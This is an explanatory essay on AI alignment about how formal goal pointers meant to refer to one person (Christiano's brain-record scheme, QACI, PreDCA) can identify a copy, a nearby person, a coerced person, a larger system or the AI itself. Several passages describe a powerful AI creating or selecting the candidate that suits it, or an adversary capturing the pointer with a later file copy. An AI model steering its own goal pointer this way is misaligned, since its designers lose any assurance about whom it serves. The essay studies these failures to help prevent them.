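# How formal value pointers can identify the wrong person

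## What a formal pointer to a person is

A formal pointer is a mathematical expression in an AI's goal that is meant to refer to one particular human. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want. For example, the goal might be to "bring about whatever this person would approve of after long reflection". If the goal is a formula, "this person" has to be a formula too, and the AI has to apply it to a model of the whole world, which includes billions of people and many other things. The formula may fit something other than the person the designers meant, and a capable AI would then work hard for the wrong party.

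### Why refer to a person at all

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, thinks human values are too complex for anyone to program explicitly. That is a reason to use a pointer instead of writing down what people value and having the AI pursue the list. Muehlhauser and Helm also conclude, from psychology and neuroeconomics, that values are too complex to program explicitly, and they recommend theories that start from what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

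Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned that thought into a definition, which appears in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*:

U(w) = the rating I would give to world w at the end of an idealized reflection.

U assigns a number to every possible world, and the AI acts to maximize the expected number. Christiano defines U indirectly because a function describing his preferences probably has no simple specification, and he wouldn't know the specification even if there were one. His definition instead describes a process that outputs the values. Until the AI knows the output, it can treat it as uncertain and act sensibly given that uncertainty.

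This approach is usually called indirect normativity, which the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* contrasts with specifying values directly. An example in *normative extrapolated volition* shows its appeal. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A list of values written before the talk would still include revenge.

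In *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum exchange about his proposal, Christiano adds an argument about fragility. Designers who try to define value itself need great precision. If they aim instead at something like "do whatever it is that people want", a rough description may be enough, because the people can supply the detail. That seems right, but the approach then depends on what the word "I" in the definition refers to. Christiano presented *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) as, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he also said he didn't think it solved the control problem.

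### Names and formulas

People who say "ask Alice" seldom have to explain which Alice they mean. Philosophers disagree about why this works. On description theories, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. On causal theories, it refers to whatever was originally given the name, and a chain of use links the speaker to that original naming.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* describes a well-known case from Saul Kripke. Suppose a speaker's only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. Under the description theory, that speaker's use of "Einstein" refers to Oppenheimer. Kripke thought this was plainly false, because the speaker is talking about Einstein and is mistaken about him. The name still refers to Einstein through a shared practice of using it, even though the speaker's description is wrong.

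A formula has no such practice behind it. It works more like the name "Neptune", which the astronomer Le Verrier stipulated for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. One planet fit that description, but when Le Verrier later used the same method to explain the orbit of Mercury, the planet he called Vulcan did not exist.

The philosopher Keith Donnellan distinguished two uses of descriptions, as *Donnellan* (deRosset, 2024) explains. "Smith's murderer is insane" is used attributively when it is about whoever murdered Smith, and referentially when it is about a certain man whom the speaker has in mind and expects the audience to recognize. A formula has only the attributive use, so what the designers had in mind makes no difference once the AI starts to evaluate it.

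Kripke held that there are strictly many names "Alice", one for each act of naming, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on names. Writing the causal chain into the formula, so that it refers to the person whose naming led to the letters "Alice", would be better than using the bare word. But a clause about causal history is one more description, and something unexpected may satisfy it.

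### Alice and her data

Suppose the designers want the pointer to refer to Alice, the intended person. A scanner records her brain activity for an hour, and she also types a long file. Both the recording and the file are strings of bits, so a goal can contain either one in full. The pointer can then be "the source of this recording" or "the author of this file".

Christiano's brain-record scheme starts from the first sort of data. The QACI scheme (question-answer counterfactual interval) starts from a stored file, and *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* describes its targets as "informational data blobs which causally relate to a human". Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA instead looks for an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing.

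A candidate is anything in the AI's model of the world that satisfies the pointer to some degree. The referent is whatever the pointer in fact picks out. A misidentification occurs when the referent is not Alice in an acceptable state.

Data about Alice will always fit more than one candidate, because data arrive through a chain of causes. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a user who tries to teach an AI what strawberries are by pressing a button whenever she sees one on a pedestal. The presses fit "strawberry", but they also fit "whatever makes this user think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". If the user slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf by accident, only the last of these explains the press, so a pure test of accuracy favors it over the concept she was trying to teach. Alice's recording also passed through a chain, from her brain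 through the scanner and the technician's software to a disk, and "the source of this recording" could mean any link in it.

### Hypotheses and the price of a bit

The AI has no direct access to Alice's world, so it evaluates the pointer separately inside each of its hypotheses, which are complete accounts of the world that it considers possible. The same formula can pick out Alice in one hypothesis and something else in another. Most of the proposals weigh the hypotheses with a simplicity prior, a rule that gives less weight to a hypothesis or program if its shortest description is longer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a description of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L.

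Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has only two hypotheses about where Alice's recording came from. In hypothesis A it came from her brain, and the full description takes 500 bits. In hypothesis B it came from something else, and the full description takes 510 bits. The ratio of B's weight to A's is 2^−510 / 2^−500 = 2^−10, or 1/1024, so A gets about 99.9% of the total and B about 0.1%. If the lengths were swapped, A would get only about 0.1%.

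Evidence can overcome A's lead. By Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data. If B gave every second of the recording twice the probability that A gave it, ten seconds would cancel A's lead, and after twenty seconds B would be ahead by a factor of 1024. But if A and B assign the recording the same probability however long it runs, their relative weights still depend only on description length.

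In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano draws an optimistic lesson from the first half of this. A slightly wrong model of a human mind makes bad predictions, so observations rule it out quickly, and the intricacy of a brain makes a person easier to specify. This argument works well against rough imitations of Alice, but not against a candidate that yields the same data she does.

The number of bits in a description also depends on the programming language used to write it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that the constant can be arbitrarily large. A description that is ten bits shorter than another in one language may therefore be ten bits longer in a different language.

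### Four outcomes

A pointer can pick out the right referent, a wrong one, several at once, or none. Hibbard (2012) encountered some of these possibilities in *Model-based Utility Functions*, while trying to stop AI agents from feeding themselves false observations in order to score well. He proposed defining the goal over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. Because the designers write the goal before the agent has learned any model, the goal has to contain specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the model it learns. To specify a person, Hibbard suggests a name and address, a physical description, images and other recordings. His example of a goal is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise".

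Hibbard tests the idea in a toy world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent can observe s and v but not r. It scores a point whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Once the agent has learned the world's rules, it finds exactly one such variable, r, and the goal works as intended. Hibbard notes that the specification could have matched nothing if there were no unobserved variable, or several things if there were more than one. When nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

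The remaining outcome occurs in the toy world if the first sensor is connected to r instead of s. Then s is the only unobserved variable, so the specification matches it uniquely and the agent pursues the wrong thing without any sign of trouble. An AI could report that it had found no Alice, or two, but it has nothing to report when a single wrong candidate fits perfectly.

Hibbard expects designers of complex agents to be able to make valid assumptions about the world and write specifications flexible enough to find a match. He takes the matching algorithms for granted. Loosening a description makes it less likely to match nothing, but more likely to match several things.

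A formula can also be unable to return "none" for a purely technical reason. If it selects the best match, it always returns something, however poor, unless the designers add a threshold below which it returns nothing. An early version of QACI, described in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, works this way. Its function for extracting Alice's file from other possible worlds would return garbage in the immense majority of them. The hope is that the cases where it works produce enough signal to outweigh the noise.

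The designers also need a rule for cases where the pointer matches several candidates. If Alice gets 70% of the weight and another candidate gets 30% (invented figures), they must have specified whether the AI should follow the candidate with more weight or a blend of the two. Hibbard points out that the match between specification and model may change as the agent learns, so the pointer may not always pick out the same candidates.

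The wrong referents that matter most for a pointer to Alice fall into five kinds:

- A copy or simulation: some other agent is running a computation that reproduces Alice's data, and the formula picks out the computation.
- Someone nearby: the formula picks out the technician who ran the scanner, or a colleague who edited the file.
- Alice, corrupted or coerced: the formula finds the right human being, but after tampering or under threat.
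- A larger system: the formula picks out the laboratory, or an entire universe, with Alice as one part of it.
- The AI itself: the AI's own computation satisfies the formula, and the AI ends up serving its own output.

Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) already raised the problems of the copy and the larger system. All five problems get worse under strong optimization, because a powerful AI may be able to create the candidate that suits it.

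### The right Alice, the wrong values

Even if the pointer correctly picks out Alice, clear-headed and free, the AI may still misread her values. Picking out the wrong person and misreading a person's values can each happen without the other. For example, if the pointer picks out the technician, the AI could read the technician's values perfectly and still not help Alice.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can misread what a person wants even if it knows her policy, π, perfectly, meaning it knows what she would do in every situation. The AI tries to split π into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. The split fits if p(R) = π.

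Say that Alice drinks coffee at eleven at night and sleeps badly. Most people would guess that she values sleep and underestimates caffeine. But there are other splits that fit everything she does:

- Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner outputs π whatever the reward. She wants nothing.
- Her reward is 1 for whichever action she in fact takes and 0 for the rest, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants exactly what she does, bad nights included.
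- Flip the sign of both parts in the previous split. She dislikes every action she takes and reliably picks the worst one available.

More observation can't help, since the AI already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy.

Their main result is that a simplicity prior doesn't single out the reasonable split. Any split that fits can generate π in one easy step, so no split can be much shorter than π. The three odd splits consist of π and a few extra instructions, so they are close to that minimum. The reasonable split must also specify which of Alice's habits are mistakes. If π takes 100,000 bits, an odd split 100,020 and the reasonable one 100,500 (all invented numbers), the prior favors the odd split by a factor of 2^480. A reversed version of the reasonable split, with −R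 as the reward and a planner that undoes the minus sign, produces the same behavior at almost the same length.

The existence of the odd splits is a theorem, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue only semi-formally, for "reasonable" programming languages, that the reasonable split is longer. One could reply that Alice's actual wants and biases might be the shortest way to generate her behavior. Even then, the reversed split would be longer by only the few bits needed for its minus signs, and no observation could widen the gap. In physics, a theory with two canceling minus signs does no harm, because people use only its predictions. But an AI that adopts the reversed split extracts −R and pursues it, which is about the worst thing it could do to Alice.

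Armstrong and Mindermann argue that breaking the tie requires a normative assumption, a premise about the person's wants or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) in effect offers one. He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an AI could infer Alice's unseen values from the ones it has already identified, as well as from her behavior.

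The theorem applies most directly to schemes that infer a utility function from what Alice does. Christiano's definition instead uses her verdict after reflection, and to predict that verdict the AI needs only π, extended to circumstances she has never been in. The word "idealized" still depends on normative assumptions, because somebody has to decide how long Alice reflects, what she gets to know, and who may talk to her in the meantime.

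## Deciding who counts as the right person

Suppose an AI evaluates "the author of this file" and picks out a flawless computer simulation of Alice. One designer calls this a failure because the AI now serves a program, while another calls it a success because the program gives every answer Alice would give. They agree about what the formula did but disagree about what it was supposed to do. Testing can't settle that disagreement, so the designers have to write down the target first.

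### Identical and exactly similar

Philosophers use the term "numerical identity" for the relation of being one and the same thing. Two neighbors who share a car own numerically the same car, but their separate copies of a book are two objects, and one can burn without harm to the other. A perfect duplicate of Alice would likewise be exactly similar to her without being numerically identical to her.

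A person's answers can't distinguish her from someone exactly like her, because both would give the same answers. A formula that picks out the right one has to use other information, such as where each person was or how she came to exist.

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, asked how much identity matters, using a thought experiment that he took from David Wiggins. It begins with a simpler operation. Surgeons move a man's whole brain into another body, and the person who wakes up has his character and seems to remember his life. Most people would agree that this is the same man. People have also survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if the surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other. Now suppose they move both halves, each into a different body, and two people wake up with his character and his memories. There seem to be three possible accounts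 of what happened to him:

- He did not survive. But he would have survived if only one half had made it, and as Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
- He is one of the two. But the halves are exactly similar, so nothing could make him one rather than the other.
- He is both. But the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognize each other if they met. If each were identical to the original man, they would also have to be identical to each other, as a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare spells out.

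One could say that the two together make up the original man. Parfit relays an awkward question from Michael Woods about this view, which is whether three people would be fighting if the two fought a duel.

Parfit concludes that the question about identity may have no answer, much as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He also thinks the man would be wrong to dread the operation as death, because his relation to each of the people who wake up contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. The only unusual thing is that this relation holds twice. Parfit provisionally calls most of what matters psychological continuity, meaning the causal links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and a person at another. Unlike identity, psychological continuity can branch, and most of the relations that make it up come in degrees rather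 than being all or nothing.

The older view is that identity itself grounds our concern for a person's future, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*. The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep both ideas. On his account, two people already shared one body and one stream of thought before the operation, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. Each person who wakes up was therefore there all along, so identity and continuity always go together. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, replied that this reconciliation can't work.

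Lewis's account has an odd result for a pointer. If surgeons will divide Alice next year, "Alice" already refers to two people today, so a formula that requires a unique match fails even before the surgery.

### Judge and beneficiary

Designers don't have to resolve this dispute, because "this person" can have two roles in a goal. The person supplies ratings of possible worlds in Christiano's definition, but receives the benefit in Hibbard's "1 when John Smith is healthy".

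A faithful copy of Alice may do the first job well. If Parfit is right, the copy's thinking continues hers as fully as her own later thinking does. Even someone who believes that identity matters can accept the copy as a very good way to find out what Alice would say.

The second job is different, because an AI that gives the copy a long and happy life while Alice lies ill has done nothing for Alice. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) recounts that Parfit thought his conclusion made the boundaries between people less morally important. A thorough follower of Parfit might therefore care less about which of the two benefits, though Alice probably would care.

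The jobs also interfere with each other. Say the AI asks for ratings of two worlds. In one, Alice's bad knee heals, and in the other, the copy's computer gets a pleasant virtual garden. Alice rates them 9 and 4. The copy has exactly her character, but it knows it is a copy and rates them 4 and 9 (all invented numbers). The copy still has her values. Both rate "things go well for me" highly, but "me" refers to someone different for each of them. The designers could ask the copy to answer on Alice's behalf, but then the goal needs a second pointer that says who Alice is, and that pointer has to identify Alice herself rather than the copy.

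### A life, a period or a moment

The designers must also decide how much of Alice's life the pointer should cover. Her whole life includes infancy and perhaps old age with dementia, and her judgments at those stages will conflict with her judgments at 42, so the designers would need a rule for combining them. Choosing a single moment avoids this conflict, but a brain frozen at an instant can't answer questions, so somebody has to run it forward and choose the conditions. A single moment also preserves whatever mood she was in. A period of a week or so gives Alice enough time to read a question and think it over overnight.

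That suits the judge. For the beneficiary, the sensible choice is the rest of Alice's life, since the AI should make her happy for more than one week in March.

Even with a date chosen, we must still choose whether a description refers to whatever fits it in each counterfactual situation or always to what actually fits it. *Naming and Necessity* (Kripke, 1980) illustrates the difference with a measuring stick. Suppose someone defines one meter as the length of stick S at time t₀, specifying a time because the stick can grow or shrink. If somebody had heated the stick just before t₀, "the length of S at t₀" would have referred to a greater length, but "one meter" would still have referred to the length S actually had. Kripke calls a term like "one meter" rigid because it refers to the same thing in every counterfactual situation, and the description only fixes what that thing is.

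A goal can use "Alice's values at t₀" rigidly or non-rigidly. Suppose the AI considers giving Alice a drug before t₀ that would make her approve of everything. If the phrase isn't rigid, the AI judges the drug by the values Alice would have after taking it, so the drug gets her full approval. If the phrase is rigid, the AI judges the drug by the values she actually has at t₀. This works best if t₀ has already passed when the AI starts, because otherwise her actual values at t₀ still depend on what the AI does.

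The designers also need to fix which person the pointer refers to. Unless they specify that "the author of this file" means whoever wrote it in the actual world, the phrase refers to a colleague in a counterfactual where that colleague wrote the file.

### Whatever fits

Kripke sets out the description theory precisely enough that a programmer could nearly implement it. A speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties, some of which may carry more weight than others. If exactly one object has most of these properties, counted by weight, the name refers to that object. Otherwise, the name doesn't refer.

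For a pointer, one could write the score of a candidate y as

score(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + wₙφₙ(y),

where φᵢ(y) is 1 if y has the i-th property and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that property's weight. Say the designers give 4 points for being the source of the recording, 3 for having typed the file, 2 for carrying staff badge 117 and 1 for living at a certain address (invented weights). Alice dictated the file to a colleague and lent him her badge. She scores 4 + 1 = 5, he scores 3 + 2 = 5, and the vote is tied.

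Under the rules in Kripke's statement, the pointer then refers to nobody. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, defends a less strict description theory, in which a term can refer to the candidate that fits best, even if the fit is imperfect. If two imperfect candidates fit about equally well, the term refers equally to both.

Kripke's main objection to the description theory is similar to the case of Einstein and the atomic bomb. Many people know the logician Kurt Gödel only as the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Even if a man named Schmidt had actually proved it, they would still mean Gödel when they used his name.

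But Kripke makes an exception. He says that a person alone in a room can resolve to use "Gödel" for whichever man proved the theorem, and that a speaker who sticks to this resolution really does refer to Schmidt. A formal pointer works the same way, so Kripke's argument gives no assurance that the pointer will identify the right person.

### Which link in the chain?

On Kripke's account, a chain of use connects a name to its bearer, so someone can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is some famous physicist. Each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a causal chain still leads back to the emperor, but his use of the name now refers to the aardvark.

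Kripke offers this as a better picture than the description theory, not as a full set of conditions. It assumes an intention to keep the same reference, and a formula has no intentions. Designers might try to supply their own intentions by writing "the person whom we mean by 'Alice'". This phrase violates Kripke's requirement that a theory of reference not rely on reference in a way that can't be eliminated. The AI would need formulas for "we" and "mean".

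They could instead leave out names and follow the physical causes, as in "the source of this recording". That leads to what philosophers call the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, asks why the name "Nana" refers to his late cat rather than to a part of her or a stretch of her life. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, points out that the cat may only have been peering around a corner when someone named her.

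The question comes up at three points, all of which apply to Alice. *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* (Papic, 2024) traces them to Kim Sterelny's original 1983 paper. The first is whether the name attaches to an individual or to a property, which for a pointer means the woman herself or a pattern of mind that a copy would share. If it attaches to an individual, the second is which one, since it could be all of Alice, her brain, or an hour of her brain. If it attaches to a property, the third is which of her many properties it is.

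Max Deutsch has argued that causation already answers the last of these questions. When hot acid cracks a glass beaker, its heat is the cause and its acidity is irrelevant, because hot water would also have cracked the beaker and cold acid would not. He thinks that a particular property of an elephant likewise causes somebody to coin the word "elephant". Papic replies that too many things pass such a test. The thickness of the glass also affected whether the beaker cracked, and every link between the elephant and the spoken word affected the naming. This is a problem because a name needs a single referent, while a crack can have many causes. The phrase "the source of this recording" also needs a single referent, but a different scanner setting would have changed the recording just as a different brain would.

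Devitt and Sterelny reluctantly proposed a mixed theory, in which the person naming a thing has to think of it under some general heading such as "animal". Jutronić objects that this brings back unexplained thoughts about things, which the causal theory was supposed to explain. That objection matters less to designers, who want a pointer that works and can do without a complete theory of the mind. But they would have to express the heading mathematically, and "the human being upstream of this recording" still fits the technician.

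Recognition doesn't settle who counts as the right person either. The philosopher Richard Miller noticed that an ability to pick out kangaroos is also an ability to pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. Similarly, a system that recognizes Alice's face will also recognize her photograph.

Devitt adds that reference matters because it explains action. A woman strokes the cat Nana because her thought was about a cat, and interpreting her thought as being about dogs would not explain anything she does. By that standard, an observer could identify the referent of an AI's pointer by watching whom the AI serves, but only after the AI had started serving that person.

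### Putnam's argument and eligible referents

Hilary Putnam's more radical doubt starts from the fact that, given enough objects, any consistent set of sentences is true under some assignment of words to things. In Devitt's example, "Nana is a cat" is also true if "Nana" refers to the neighbor's dog Fido and "cat" refers to dogs. Putnam thought that requiring the right causal connection doesn't help, because this only adds another sentence whose words, including "cause", can also be reassigned.

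Lewis and Devitt reply that this confuses a constraint with a description of the constraint. The referent has to stand in the right relation, and it isn't enough for a sentence about that relation to come out true somehow. Lewis then looks for the constraint in the referents themselves. Things whose boundaries follow real divisions in nature are more eligible for words to refer to. His example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The right interpretation best balances the eligibility of the referents with the truth of what people say. Weatherson notes in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that philosophers dispute how central this idea was to Lewis's wider theory of meaning.

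Putnam's argument applies in full only when the meaning of every word is open at once, so a designer whose formula contains Alice's actual recording has less reason to worry. That case resembles Lewis's example of a detective who adds "Jack the Ripper" to a language that already works. The risk is much greater for a formula that accepts any physical process with the same structure as Alice's brain, because almost any system with enough parts has that structure under a sufficiently free mapping.

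A simplicity prior partly serves the same purpose as eligibility, which Lewis measures by the length of the chain of definitions needed to reach a thing from the basic properties of physics. A gerrymandered object needs a very long chain. But Lewis concedes in a footnote that a brief stage of a rabbit, or an undetached part of one, seems hardly less eligible than the rabbit. So eligibility can rule out the sparrow and the shoe, but it barely separates Alice from her brain or from the stage of her that existed last Tuesday.

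### Where the pointers fall

Hibbard suggests specifying a person by a cluster of descriptions. A causal clause in a formula, such as "the source of this recording", is still a description, though it seems closer to Kripke's view. Lewis calls this approach causal descriptivism, and PreDCA's search for a precursor of the AI is another example of it. QACI combines an exact description, the bits of a stored file, with a causal step from the question to the answer.

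Lewis prefers causal descriptivism himself, but he advises causal theorists not to give up a genuine causal theory for it. Someone writing a formula has to use causal descriptivism. The nearest thing to a genuine causal pointer is a physical arrangement, such as a keyboard wired to the AI. The keyboard connects the AI to Alice regardless of what anyone believes about her, but it will connect the AI just as well to whoever uses it next.

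### An acceptance test for Alice

A short acceptance test would give separate answers for the two jobs. The dates here are invented.

| | Alice as judge | Alice as beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Accept a copy that her own team made from her and checked against her. Reject one that some other agent runs for its own purposes. All accepted copies share one vote. | Accept only the woman herself. |
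| Times | Start from Alice as she was from 1 to 7 March, before the AI began to run. | From the AI's first day to the end of her life. |
| Influences | Allow facts, rest and arguments with people she chose. Reject threats, drugs and anything the AI selected for its effect on her answer. | Irrelevant. If someone threatens Alice, she is still the person to help. |
| Differences in answers | Allow about as much variation as she shows herself. | Irrelevant. She can change her mind completely and still be Alice. |

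Because Alice and her copies share one vote, an AI can't win an argument by making more copies of whichever Alice agrees with it. The second column requires evidence about a particular body and its history, since no questionnaire can tell Alice from her duplicate.

The last row needs a numerical threshold. Suppose Alice answers 200 questions, answers them again a week later, and changes 12 of her answers (these numbers are also invented). A candidate that differs from her on 12 answers then matches her about as closely as she matches herself, and requiring a perfect match would reject Alice too. The content of the differences also matters. Twelve scattered differences about music and holidays are harmless, but a candidate should fail if all twelve would give the AI more control. It should also fail if it differs on even one question that Alice marked beforehand as irreversible and answered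 the same way both times.

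## How existing schemes pick out their person

Designers can use the acceptance test to determine which referents would satisfy them, but the AI still needs a rule for finding one. In QACI, PreDCA and the brain-record scheme, the designers write a formula and the AI searches its hypotheses for whatever fits it. In MetaEthical.AI and assistance games, the designers settle who the person is before the AI starts, so there is no search.

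### The brain-record scheme

Christiano published the brain-record scheme on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on April 21, 2012. It defines Alice by her behavior:

1. Isolate Alice and record the inputs that reach her brain, together with the outputs it produces.
2. Consider every program that turns the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.
3. Weight each of these programs by the simplicity prior.
4. Treat the weighted programs as Alice. To find out how she would respond to something new, feed it to all of them and let them vote by weight.

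If W(p) is the weight of program p, the probability that "Alice" responds to a new input x with output y is

P(y | x) = (total W of the programs that output y on x) / (total W of all the programs).

Suppose three programs reproduce the recording, and the second and third are 2 and 3 bits longer than the first. Their weights are in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/8, so their shares of the vote are about 73%, 18% and 9%. If the first and third output "yes" for a new question and the second outputs "no", Alice's answer is "yes" with probability 82%.

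Christiano's later summary, in *What is paul-boxing?*, uses only the simplest model consistent with the recorded behavior, which here would be the first program. Both versions must allow for noise, since a real brain doesn't respond identically twice. The natural fix is to have each program assign probabilities to outputs, and to update the programs' weights by Bayes' rule.

The rule picks out its person only through the recording, without using the words "Alice", "human" or "brain". The simplicity prior determines how to extend the recording to situations that Alice never faced.

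Once the AI has a definition of Alice, the other half of the proposal places her simulation in a hypothetical environment with very powerful computers and as much time as she needs, and the AI adopts whatever values she eventually settles on. Designers who are short of time can therefore leave the hard philosophy to her. Christiano calls this "explicit" extrapolation because it specifies what a person would actually do in a favorable setting instead of naming some abstract ideal. The simulation could be far too large for any real computer, but the AI needn't run it because it can act while uncertain of the result.

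Christiano considers extrapolation the more important half. He thinks his later work mostly supersedes the model of a person in a box, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "crypt", and that the box was never really necessary. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, listed the proposal's feasibility as a research project for volunteers, next to a newer proposal by Christiano that avoids learning values at all. So the scheme has no active developer, but its central step, taking the simplest program that fits the data, reappears in QACI.

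### QACI: finding a file

QACI replaces the brain recording with an ordinary computer file. Alice stores a question file, q, and perhaps a day later she stores an answer. The AI then works out what answer she would have stored if the file had contained a different question. The "interval" in the scheme's name is the time between the two files, and whatever happens during it turns the question into an answer.

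To do this, the AI has to find q inside a complete physical description of a universe, where nothing is labeled "file" or "computer". Leake and Persson, working at the research group Orthogonal, published a formula for this in 2023. It uses a pair of programs:

- f takes a world-state ω, which is a full description of the universe at one time, and splits it into the file b and everything else, which they call τ.
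- g does the reverse. It takes any file b′ of the same length, together with τ, and builds the world-state in which b′ sits where b was.

If g inserts a file and f then reads the result, f must return the same file and the same τ, for every possible file of that length. A pair of programs therefore fails if it can read Alice's question but garbles other questions, or if its insertions change what f counts as the rest of the world.

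Many pairs pass this test, and each gets a weight. In simplified form,

weight = K(f, g) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [ S(ω, ω′) / (T_f + T_g) ],

where ω′ = g(b′, τ) is the world-state with b′ inserted.

**K(f, g)** is the simplicity of the pair. Shorter programs get more weight, roughly as under the simplicity prior. The scheme locates several files, and the pairs that locate them can share background information, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory out of the physics. That information adds bits to the description only once. τ adds no bits, however large it is, because f produces it from the world-state and it needs no separate description.

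**δ(ω)** reflects when the match occurs. The formula starts from an earlier world-state and gives weight to the states that follow, with less for later ones. For each pair, it then keeps only the states with the highest δ among those in which the pair finds the file. This normally selects the earliest match, although in a quantum universe δ also depends on how much weight a branch carries. Leake and Persson want to stop an adversary from capturing the pointer by making another copy of the file later. But the formula selects states separately for each pair, so a different pair that works only on a later copy can still receive some weight.

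The weights in δ fall off as 1/(n + 1)², where n is the number of steps, so step 99 gets a hundredth of the weight of step 9. If the weights halved with every step instead, step 99 would get 2^−90 of the weight of step 9, and any file created billions of years after the start of the universe would have practically no weight.

**S(ω, ω′)** measures how much history the real and altered world-states share. It is high if there are earlier states from which both could easily have developed. An insertion that changes only the contents of a disk therefore gets more weight than one that also rearranges the building.

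**T_f and T_g** are the numbers of computing steps the two programs take. Dividing by them favors pairs that read the file over pairs that perform a vast computation and find the file in its output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pair A reads the disk directly and takes 1,000 steps, while pair B is 3 bits shorter but takes 64,000 steps. The two have equal δ and S. B's shorter length multiplies its weight by 8, and its extra steps divide it by 64, so B has an eighth of A's weight. If steps did not affect the weight, B would have eight times A's weight.

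The weights for one file usually add up to much less than 1. Their total measures how well a hypothesis contains the file at all, so a universe without Alice's question contributes very little to the AI's decision.

### QACI: from question to signed answer

One file might not be enough to locate a particular moment in a universe, so the AI also receives two very large collections of data about its surroundings. The designers produce the first, μ₁, before the question exists, and the second, μ₂, after the question but before they start the AI. The formula searches the universe's whole history for μ₁, then searches the future of μ₁ for q followed by μ₂. This order places the question before the AI's launch.

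This addresses a concern raised in the earlier, simpler version of the scheme, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. That version located both a known question and a known answer, but it had no penalty for computing time or preference for early matches. The sketch notes that its formula could find question-answering processes anywhere, including in the future, and suggests strongly favoring those that causally precede the AI.

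Once the formula has located q, g replaces it with a new question q′, and the altered universe runs forward. The AI then searches that future for an answer, using the same location formula. But it doesn't know in advance what the answer is, and a future world contains an enormous number of strings. So Leake and Persson require the answer file to have the form

signed answer = H(π, q′) followed by π,

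where π is the content of the answer and H is a hash, a function that turns any input into a string of fixed length that is hard to predict without doing the calculation. For every possible π, the formula asks how much weight the complete signed file gets. Stray data will hardly ever begin with the correct hash of what follows, so this test removes almost everything that isn't a deliberate answer to q′.

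Leake and Persson provisionally set the length of the hash at 2³¹ bits, about 268 megabytes. The question and the signed answer have the same length, so the question file must also be larger than that. They chose a hash that takes a lot of computation because they want a computer in Alice's world to do the work. They don't yet have a formal way to check that f, g or the AI isn't doing it instead.

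Alice has no secret key, although "signed" may suggest that she does. The hash depends only on the answer and the question, so it shows that a file answers q′ but not who wrote the file.

The first question could be something like "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the right length. The formula evaluates the answer as a piece of mathematics, which should produce a function that scores every available action between 0 and 1. The answer's inputs include the hypothesis about the universe and the location of the question, so Alice can write an answer that asks further questions by the same method and continues one day's work in another counterfactual day.

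Finally, the AI combines the scores across hypotheses and locations. For each location of the question, the formula rescales the weights of the resulting scoring functions so that they add up to 1, because an answer that is harder to find shouldn't count for less once the question has been found. The simplest method is a weighted average. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder for one scoring function to gain influence by threatening others, but they mark both options as tentative.

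They believe the formalization has most of its critical details filled in. But it is a mathematical definition that no one could run as a program, because it sums over all possible universes and all possible pairs of programs. The AI would have to make informed guesses about the result. The 2023 version covers only one decision by the AI, although that decision could be to run again with different inputs.

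### PreDCA: who could have prevented the AI?

Kosoy's scheme, which began in 2022 as PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), starts from the AI's origins. It uses the fact that whoever built the AI could have decided not to. This is a fact about the AI's place in the world, so the scheme doesn't need a stored recording or file.

The scheme relies on a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis about the universe also specifies which programs the universe is running. A person counts as such a program, whether it runs on neurons or chips. In terms of the qua problem, the pointer refers to a pattern of mind rather than a particular body.

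In a hypothesis, another agent H is a precursor of the AI, G, if H could have followed some policy under which G's code would never have run. Alice is a precursor if she could have declined to press the start button. The colleague who could have cut the power is also a precursor, and perhaps Alice's grandmother is too. A person whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, which excludes anyone the AI later creates.

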